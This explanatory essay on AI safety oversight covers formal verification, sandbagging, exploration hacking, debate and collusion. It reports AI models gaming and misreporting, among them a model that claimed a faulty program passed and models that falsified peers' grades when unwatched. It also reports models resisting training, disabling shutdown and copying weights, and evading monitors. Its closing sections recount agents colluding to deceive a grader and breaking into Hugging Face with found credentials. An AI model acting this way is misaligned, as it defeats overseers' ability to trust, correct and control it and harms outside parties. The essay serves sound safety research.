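*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. The paper puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about half, with software responsible for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

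According to the critique, harm is even harder to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. Misinformation may not have a workable definition, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot also cannot confirm that the proof describes the one they are using.

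Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. Where people are too complicated to predict, the world model can allow a range of behaviour, and the proof must then hold for all of it, as the payment proof does for the agent's requests. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs accurate predictions only about whatever affects its success, whereas a safety proof also has to cover side effects that the planner can ignore. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

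Narrower specifications avoid some of the difficulty. A commenter on the critique points out that the programme's examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. The proof would cover the pathogens on the list, but not newly designed ones.

Another option is to replace the neural network with code that can be proved correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, a speaker describes a toy case in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add numbers into readable code. A formal tool then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its priorities but notes a limit of this approach, which is that a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a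 rocket but not the one their own brain uses to recognise a parent's face. Reading a supplier's email is probably more like recognising a face than steering a rocket.

Events since 2024 have supported both sides. ARIA, a British research agency, funds a programme based on these ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also considers it less likely that governments will soon agree to require such guarantees for powerful AI. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

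The critique accepted that AI would help with proving, but predicted that modelling and specification would remain the hard part. So far that prediction seems right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, companies will be tempted to let a model write the specification too. Suppose the purchasing company gives a model the sentence "no payment above $500 without a manager's approval" and asks for a formal rule and a proof. The model writes that every payment above $500 must have an approval, and defines an approval as any text in the approval field. The proof is correct, but the agent can still buy $800 worth of chairs without a manager's approval, either by making two payments of $400 or by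 typing "ok" in the field.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* collects real ways a proof can pass its check without establishing what was intended. A careless definition can make a theorem trivially true, and an assumption that the program always finishes can make a proof useless. A model may also prove something about a simplified copy of the program. In one case, an early version of Gemini received a deliberately faulty sorting program to test. It corrected the program while copying it, tested the corrected copy, and reported that the original had passed.

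Specifications can also be too weak or cover too little. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that never made files smaller. In 105 million test runs, a Claude agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the archive reader, which had no proofs, and a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

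Human experts make mistakes in specifications too. In a dispute over libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof. The library's developer, Cryspen, had said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. The company can test a specification on cases where it already knows the answer. A good specification should reject the record of a day with an unapproved $620 payment and that of a day with the split chair order, and accept the record of a day when the agent followed the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using models to look for cases where two versions of a specification give different results. A manager can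 then decide which version is right.

### When the checker is wrong

The argument for untrusted provers assumes that the checker is correct. Every Lean proof depends on Lean's *kernel*, the small program that makes the final check. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

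A second checker, nanoda, did not help in this case. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda. Six days before this correction, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases and wrote that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," as quoted by Openwall (2026).

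Other false proofs bypass the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short one. A Lean function for extracting part of a text gave one result according to its logical definition and another when it ran as compiled code. Lean could derive any statement from that contradiction. However, Lean's list of the proof's axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled code, so Anthropic's requirement of exactly three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

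These bugs matter most when the prover can gain by exploiting them, as a model might if training rewards it for every proof that passes. A company that lets its purchasing agent write the proofs should run the checker on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, require each proof to pass a second checker, and inspect the list of axioms.

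## Sandbagging: when the searcher does not try

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model that sandbags while searching for violations may withhold what it finds, leaving the company with an empty report that looks the same as one from a thorough search of a safe agent. If a model withholds a proof instead, the company at least knows that it has no guarantee.

### Four reasons for an empty report

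Suppose the purchasing agent could leak the customer table by hiding it in an image file. The company asks a copy of the agent to search for leaks, and the copy reports none. There are four possible reasons:

- *It can't find the leak.* The copy doesn't know that an image can carry a data table.
- *Its instructions were poor.* The company told it to check emails for customer names, so it never considered attachments. Haste can also leave gaps, as it did when Anthropic, wanting to disclose its models' break-ins quickly, missed the fourth.
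- *It refuses the task.* The copy answers that it won't help anyone steal customer data.
- *It holds back on purpose.* The copy thinks of image files and leaves them out of its report, or steers its search away from attachments.

Refusals are usually the easiest of these to spot. When Hall and Thompson asked models to review agents' logs, two Claude models declined, and nobody could have mistaken their refusals for clean logs. The refusals would have done harm only if an automated system had recorded them as "no violation". Refusals can also have mundane causes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a rise in refusals of requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced the rise to an imbalance in its training data that had led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Correcting the imbalance required no training on safety research.

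A model can also refuse by giving a bad answer. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models sometimes knowingly gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology to avoid disclosing harmful information. A searcher might likewise leave its worst finding out of the report because a description could help criminals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers could cause such behaviour by accident if they train a model not to refuse explicitly and it learns to underperform quietly instead.

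### Why a searcher might hold back

When the searcher is a copy of the target, every violation it reports gives the company a reason to retrain or restrict a system just like it. Suppose the purchasing agent has come to prefer one supplier and breaks the spending rule to favour it. If its copy shares this preference, an honest report would lead to training that removes the preference. Jang and colleagues describe a related motive, in which a model hides its skill at monitoring because developers could use that skill to detect the model's own faults.

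The same motive would do less damage in most other work, because people can check the result. If the agent orders toner badly, the toner doesn't arrive, and if it writes bad code, the code fails its tests. A search is harder to check because people don't know what violations there are to find. Suppose there are ten, and the searcher could find eight but reports three. The company confirms all three and may well be pleased, since nothing in the report points to the five the searcher withheld. Planting known flaws allows a partial check, as long as the searcher can't tell which ones were planted.

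### Training the searcher to try harder

A company that doesn't know why a report is empty can still train the searcher to do better. In reinforcement learning, the searcher makes many attempts and earns a reward for each violation that the judge confirms. Suppose it opens attachments in one attempt out of ten and finds more leaks in those attempts. Those attempts earn more reward, so training makes opening attachments more common, whether the searcher had skipped them through habit or on purpose. Training must also penalize false reports, or the searcher will learn to report everything. If the company has examples of successful searches, it can also use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the searcher to imitate them.

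*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) measured how well both kinds of training recover a hidden ability. Its *password-locked models* performed at full strength when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers tried to restore full performance without the password, then used the password to check how much was still missing.

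A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered hidden ability in the others.

The task most like a search for violations was explaining what was wrong with a faulty program. Training the model to imitate good explanations left it far below its performance with the password. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability if the model's starting performance was good enough. Results were worse on mathematics because the model almost never succeeded at first, which left the training almost nothing to reward.

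Imitation also had a limit when a weaker model wrote the demonstrations. The locked models ended up better than that model, but often far below their own ability. A developer that uses its strongest model as the searcher may have this problem, because it has no stronger model to write the demonstrations.

These were small models that followed a simple rule about when to perform badly. They had no plan to resist the training.

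### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. In *exploration hacking*, a model strategically changes what it tries during training to influence the outcome. To protect the image trick, the searcher would avoid opening attachments throughout training so that it was never rewarded for trying the trick.

The effect is easy to calculate for GRPO, a common training method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. The training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group:

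advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight searches find the leak and earn 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful searches get an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

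Suppose opening attachments always reveals the leak. A searcher that opens them in 20% of attempts will have at least one success in 83% of groups of eight. One that opens them in 0.1% of attempts will have a success in fewer than 1% of groups. Training will barely improve its results, just as if it lacked the ability, and the developer may conclude that these results are the best the searcher can do.

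Researchers had mostly discussed this as a theoretical possibility. In 2025, a workshop paper by members of the same team reported reasoning models that resisted such training on biosecurity questions. Jang and colleagues followed with broader experiments in 2026, in which they trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to underperform in particular situations. On programming problems, it normally passed about 65% of the tests, but only about 20% when the code contained a sign of safety testing.

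Reinforcement learning then had little effect on the 20% figure in the most thoroughly prepared version, while a less thoroughly prepared version improved to two or three times its starting level. Instructions alone were not enough to make a model resist training. On another programming test, a model only told to underperform returned to normal performance within 100 training steps, while a specially trained one kept underperforming for more than 500.

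So a model can resist this kind of training if someone has prepared it to. The researchers also tested whether models would resist without that preparation. They told leading models that they were in training, and sometimes that a high score would lead to shutdown or retraining. With little further information, the models rarely underperformed to avoid a training update. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

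In a more realistic version, 12 models had to learn about their situation by reading files. A judge model classified 17.9% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. More often, models reasoned about the training without acting on it. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack a natural tendency to hack exploration. A rate of 18% seems high for that conclusion, although the scenario was designed to provoke self-preservation. The experiment also involved no actual training, which a model could block only by underperforming consistently for a long time.

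Imitation worked well because it doesn't depend on what the model tries. Ten steps of supervised fine-tuning raised the locked model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 80% to 98%. For programming, the researchers filtered a smaller model's solutions for quality, and about 100 steps of training on them were enough. The purchasing company could similarly run many searches with a weaker model it trusts, then train the stronger searcher on the ones that found a confirmed violation.

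Training was also harder to resist when scores had many levels. The models resisted it less successfully on programming problems with several tests each than on multiple-choice questions, because training can use the differences between attempts that pass different numbers of tests. A searcher could therefore resist training to find leaks more easily than training to find overspends, which the company can score by size.

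### The UK's auditing games

Jang and colleagues could also detect their locked models. A monitor that saw only the finished code and a short justification could tell a locked model from weaker models with similar scores. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and their models reasoned openly about underperforming.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, set a harder test. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password, and the other three were honest. The red team gave some models harmless quirks, such as double negatives or sudden switches of language. A blue team, which had a small honest model for comparison, then had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which of five sets of tasks.

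After 160 person-hours without permission to train the five models, the blue team had classified one correctly. It correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging, but it also suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was also sandbagging.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it judged two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises, the only tasks on which Oak underperformed. The researchers did this training after the game, and one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

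| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Quirks and ordinary mistakes looked suspicious |
| Trying other prompts | Oak improved most, Cedar little | Some improved more than Cedar |
| Reading internal activity for signs of deception | Clear signal in Cedar, none usable in Oak | Double negatives caused false alarms |
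| Training on one correct example of the same task | Restored full performance in both | Scores sometimes rose too |
| Training on a different task | Usually worked on Cedar, not on Oak | The comparison model also improved |
| Training to stop refusals | No improvement | No improvement |

False alarms accounted for much of the failure. One honest model, Yew, was a copy of the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team knew that the comparison model was harmless, yet the team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. It had expected a larger model to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes seemed deliberate.

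Training also caused false alarms. Training on one demonstration raised another honest model's score on science questions by ten percentage points. The size of an improvement also doesn't reliably measure what a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain must have come from somewhere else.

Adding random noise to a model's weights was another inconclusive test. Jang and colleagues found that moderate noise could disrupt their locked model's underperformance and temporarily improve its results. In the auditing game's models, the best result with noise was on average about 9% better than normal on tasks where the model was sandbagging and about 4% better where it wasn't, so a company could easily mistake an ordinary improvement for a sign of sandbagging, or the reverse.

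Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on the task being tested, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The purchasing company could train its searcher this way and then repeat the search. It would still want to know whether the searcher had held back deliberately, because the searcher is a copy of the agent, and holding back would suggest that the agent also has something to hide.

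Oak underperformed selectively, and training it on other tasks didn't restore its performance on hacking exercises, so a searcher that learns to report every overspend might still withhold leaks. The games also used tasks with clear correct answers, which made demonstrations easy to write. In an open-ended search, the company can demonstrate only the kinds of violation it already knows about. The games involved only ten models, counting a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often each method works. Real sandbagging could be easier to detect than Oak's or Cedar's if the model has to reason about it in writing, or harder to remove if the model adapts to the training.

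### Are models able to hide what they are doing?

A developer can also argue that its models are too bad at hiding things to sandbag successfully. Anthropic made this case for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Difficult tasks usually require the model to reason in writing, where monitors can read it, and the model did poorly in tests of secrecy. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. It also couldn't reliably keep a password secret from an AI investigator over long conversations, and neither could any other recent Claude model.

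A model with something to hide would have a reason to fail these tests. Anthropic considers deliberate failure unlikely, partly because scores on the secret-task tests changed plausibly from one generation to the next. It doubts that the model could have matched that trend on purpose without some sign in its reasoning. However, Anthropic was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on the password test and on a test of performing a harmless action at a chosen low rate. In another evaluation, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions and deliberately submitted a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious.

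Anthropic admits several other limits. A version of Mythos Preview with fewer refusals did no better on SHADE-Arena, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. But the company didn't train the model on the tests themselves, so it couldn't rule out sandbagging for other reasons. The tests also placed the secret in the prompt, which may make it harder to hide than an aim the model already has. And because of a technical error, the programs that calculated rewards had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, which may have affected how openly the model reasons. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its results, but less confident than it had been for earlier models.

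The argument is weakest for the kind of sandbagging that matters in a search. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may not require much step-by-step reasoning. A secret break-in takes planning that a monitor might notice, but a searcher can leave a leak undiscovered just by not opening an attachment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, opens its case on misalignment with the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

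thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence, because it comes from tests that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. The claim also matters because Anthropic treats the absence of warning signs as reassuring, and thezvi doubts that the company would notice them, given how late it discovered the break-ins. On sandbagging, thezvi expects developers to catch the deliberate kind eventually but is less optimistic about models that underperform from lack of motivation, which already happens to some extent. A searcher like that has no secret to give away, though rewards for confirmed finds might still make it work harder.

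Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not test the models' covert abilities. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, and made no redactions.

Anthropic's April report suggests a more informative test, which is to train a hidden aim into a model and measure whether the model reveals it during realistic work. The purchasing company could adapt this by training one copy of its agent to protect a known leak, asking that copy to search for leaks, and checking whether the company's usual monitoring detects that the copy is holding back.

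## Debate, rewards for exposure, and collusion between copies

A copy of the purchasing agent may hold back in a search because an honest report would lead to changes in a system just like it. The company can try to outweigh this motive by rewarding the copy for each violation it exposes and taking that reward from the agent that committed the violation. This makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that the copy gains exactly what the agent loses. GPT-Red and its defenders trained with similarly opposed incentives.

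### When paying for exposure works

Suppose two copies, A and B, review each other's work, and each knows that the other has broken a rule. A confirmed report moves one point of reward from the offender to the reporter. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| A stays silent | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

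Whatever B does, A is one point better off reporting, and the same is true for B.

Now suppose that any confirmed report leads the company to retrain the model behind both copies, and that each copy would give up three points to avoid retraining.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | −3, −3 | −2, −4 |
| A stays silent | −4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by staying silent as long as it puts the chance of B reporting below two thirds. The points that move between the copies still add up to zero, but the game as a whole is not zero-sum, because both copies also have a stake in something besides those points.

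The company could raise the reward to four points, which would make reporting the better choice again whatever the other copy does. But this assumes the copies choose independently. If they are so alike that they always make the same choice, the rewards cancel out, and each copy gets 0 for silence and −3 for reporting, however large the reward is. A bonus from the company, on top of the transfer, could solve this, but it would also let the copies gain points by breaking rules on purpose and reporting each other.

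### Debating whether a plan is safe

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to let a new supplier manage the office's stationery, and the company asks two copies, Alice and Bob, whether the plan keeps customer records inside the company:

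1. Alice answers that it does, and Bob that it doesn't.
2. Bob points out that the plan gives the supplier access to a folder of old orders.
3. Alice replies that the folder contains only product codes and prices.
4. Bob names an order from March that went directly to a customer and includes a home address.
5. The manager, who is the judge, opens that order, sees the address and declares Bob the winner.

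The manager has read only one order, not the plan or the rest of the folder. If the case for a plan rests on 20 claims, each of those on 20 more, and each of those on another 20, the bottom level has 8,000 claims, and the manager needs to check only one. Nobody assigns the sides, so Alice and Bob may give the same answer. Once training has made the answers reliable, the company can use them without holding a debate each time.

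Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They tested this on a small scale with a program recognising handwritten digits from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What the complexity result says

Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge working alone can solve the problems in a class called P, where the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the size of the question. If one AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can handle the larger class NP. With an opponent, the judge can also settle questions of the form

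there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Here *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's argument, *y* is Bob's reply, and *H* is the judge's decision, which is 1 if Alice wins. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that debate with enough rounds can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take exponentially long.

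One of their examples, counting prime numbers, also works for payments. Suppose Alice says that 1,240 of a million payments lacked a genuine approval. She must also give the number for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, the number for at least one half is wrong, and Bob identifies it. After about 20 rounds, a single payment remains, and the manager checks it.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a fixed procedure that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and leave open whether people judge well enough. The game must also remain zero-sum, and they warn that a strong misaligned debater might hack the software so that both sides win forever. The other debater could win by exposing the attempt, but might prefer to let both sides win.

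### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters with limited computing power face the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which an argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number like RSA-2048, whose two prime factors are secret. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

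Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't say which without factoring the number, which no known method can do efficiently. If Bob guesses, Alice can divide the chosen range into ten smaller ranges. Alice could similarly defend the stationery plan with hundreds of claims about the supplier's software, and Bob might have good reason to think that one is false without being able to identify it. The problem also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

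In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, divides the argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process by dividing that claim further, and human judgement settles the final claim. If Alice correctly names the direction of Bob's error, her reward increases with the size of the error.

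For the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, even though the argument as a whole is certainly false. If Alice picks a true claim, Bob's probability is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to one point, so she can't earn much without knowing where the flaw is.

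An honest Alice wins if she can answer every question the argument raises and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among studies of a drug, two thirds of which found that it works. In this example, *ρ* is 4.

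Stability is a demanding condition for a rule the agent must never break. A 30-step plan is safe only if all 30 steps are. If each step has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, and no two steps ever break it in the same run, the plan has a 30% chance of breaking it, so *ρ* is 30. The claim that a plan breaks the rule is much more stable, because it can rest on a single bad step, which gives a *ρ* of 1. Redundancy can make a safety argument equally stable. If three separate controls each enforce the spending limit, the argument's conclusion fails only if all three controls fail, and *ρ* is again 1.

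The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is the safer mistake. The computation Bob needs also grows by a factor of eight with each additional claim per level, so the method suits arguments with only a few claims at each level. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.

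The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes both limitations for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of its claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

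Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the conclusion is true if a majority do. If it is false, Alice must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of picking one of those. Over three such levels, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least one in 64. About 190 debates would then catch Alice with 95% probability, even though there are nearly a million claims at the bottom.

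Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without knowing more about how the judge decides. If the safety of each step in the 30-step plan rests on 30 further claims, all of which must be true, the bound is on the order of 30 × 30, or 900 checks. There are also 900 claims, so debate doesn't reduce the number of checks unless the company can restructure the argument.

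### Experiments with models and people

Google DeepMind has used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model judging the answers (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). When the solver trained alone, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer.

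Debate raised peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training. The result shows that one model can learn to expose its own errors when the reward favours doing so. However, the model had no evident incentive beyond the reward to hide those errors, whereas a purchasing agent might have one, such as avoiding retraining.

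The critic could also cheat by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think such exploitation is probably the default result of debate training. They prevented it with limits of up to 150 words, but these also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws properly.

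People have benefited from debate more consistently than weaker models have. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between two answers on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging but still leaves more than 40% wrong. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer.

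Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Groups of people did best with weighted voting, reaching 65.3%. Groups of copies of one model did not improve significantly, and a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. A company that uses debate to check its agent should therefore first measure how well its judge does on cases with known answers.

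Debate can cause the violation it is meant to prevent. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters may still disclose unwanted information in the transcript. If Bob quotes customer records to prove that a folder contains them, he exposes those records to anyone who can read the debate.

### What collusion requires

Two copies could also agree, openly or tacitly, not to expose each other. For this kind of *collusion* to succeed, four things have to be in place:

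- *A shared aim*, such as avoiding retraining or getting a good score for both.
- *Recognition of the other party.* The searcher has to realise that the target is a copy, or at least an ally.
- *A way to coordinate*, which may be a message, a signal hidden in ordinary text, or simply the expectation that the other copy will reason in the same way.
- *Little risk of exposure.* Either copy could lose a great deal if a third reviewer reports them both, or if the violation turns out to be one that the company planted.

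The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that collusion among many different AI systems would be fragile. Systems with different training, information and tasks are less likely to share an aim, and a single honest one can expose the rest. Suppose ten reviewers see the same violation, and each has an 80% chance of concealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten conceal it is only about 11%.

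Copies of one model tend to make the same choices because the same training gave them the same inclinations. If one copy would stay silent in a given situation, the others probably would too, even without communicating, and the chance that all ten stay silent could be close to 80%. A copy that understands this can also use its own choice to predict the others' choices, which leads to the case where rewards cancel out. The company can weaken the effect by giving the copies different information, but using different models addresses the cause, which is the shared training.

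### Do models protect other models?

The shared aim need not be self-interest. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether a model would protect another model when its task did not call for it. All eight models tested did so in some runs, including GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Models introduced errors on purpose, disabled shutdown processes and copied another model's weights elsewhere. According to *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), following instructions in these tests would have led to another AI's shutdown.

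The behaviour closest to a dishonest search was dishonest grading. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models inflated the scores of weaker peers to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. Some appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was. A company that only checks its AI judges openly could miss this.

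These tests show that current models can protect one another without being told to, but not how often they would in ordinary work. The researchers made the shutdown a direct consequence of the task, whereas a purchasing agent reviewing another agent's invoices would rarely know that the other agent could be shut down as a result. The researchers also named their fictional company OpenBrain, like the AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, so a model could have recognised the test or acted out a familiar story.

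### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated against the purpose of a test without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and was supposed to work in isolation. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way.

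*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the transcripts and free use of its models. OpenAI could redact confidential details from their report.

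Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and on the evening of July 8 one of them used the store to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

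The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they organised large projects to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes after other agents pressured them. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the calculated flags would have been enough for a perfect score.

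The agents' search for information about the grader led them to Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. The attack slowed early on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at once, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

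All four conditions for collusion seem to have been present. The agents wanted to pass the same kind of test, recognised one another as peers, and had found an unintended channel. They also showed little concern about people catching them and rarely reasoned about hiding. Being copies seems to have helped. Agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense alone, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because similar models with similar tasks already shared the context. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations.

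Drexler's argument depends on at least one agent breaking with the others, and hardly any did. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join it. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But a scan of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. If the agents had decided independently, the rule of three would put the chance that a given agent would try to alert someone below about 0.25%. But they did not decide independently, and some saw no easy way to reach a person.

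### One of the models reviews the evidence

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, so it was searching for violations by copies of itself, as well as by a second model from the same company.

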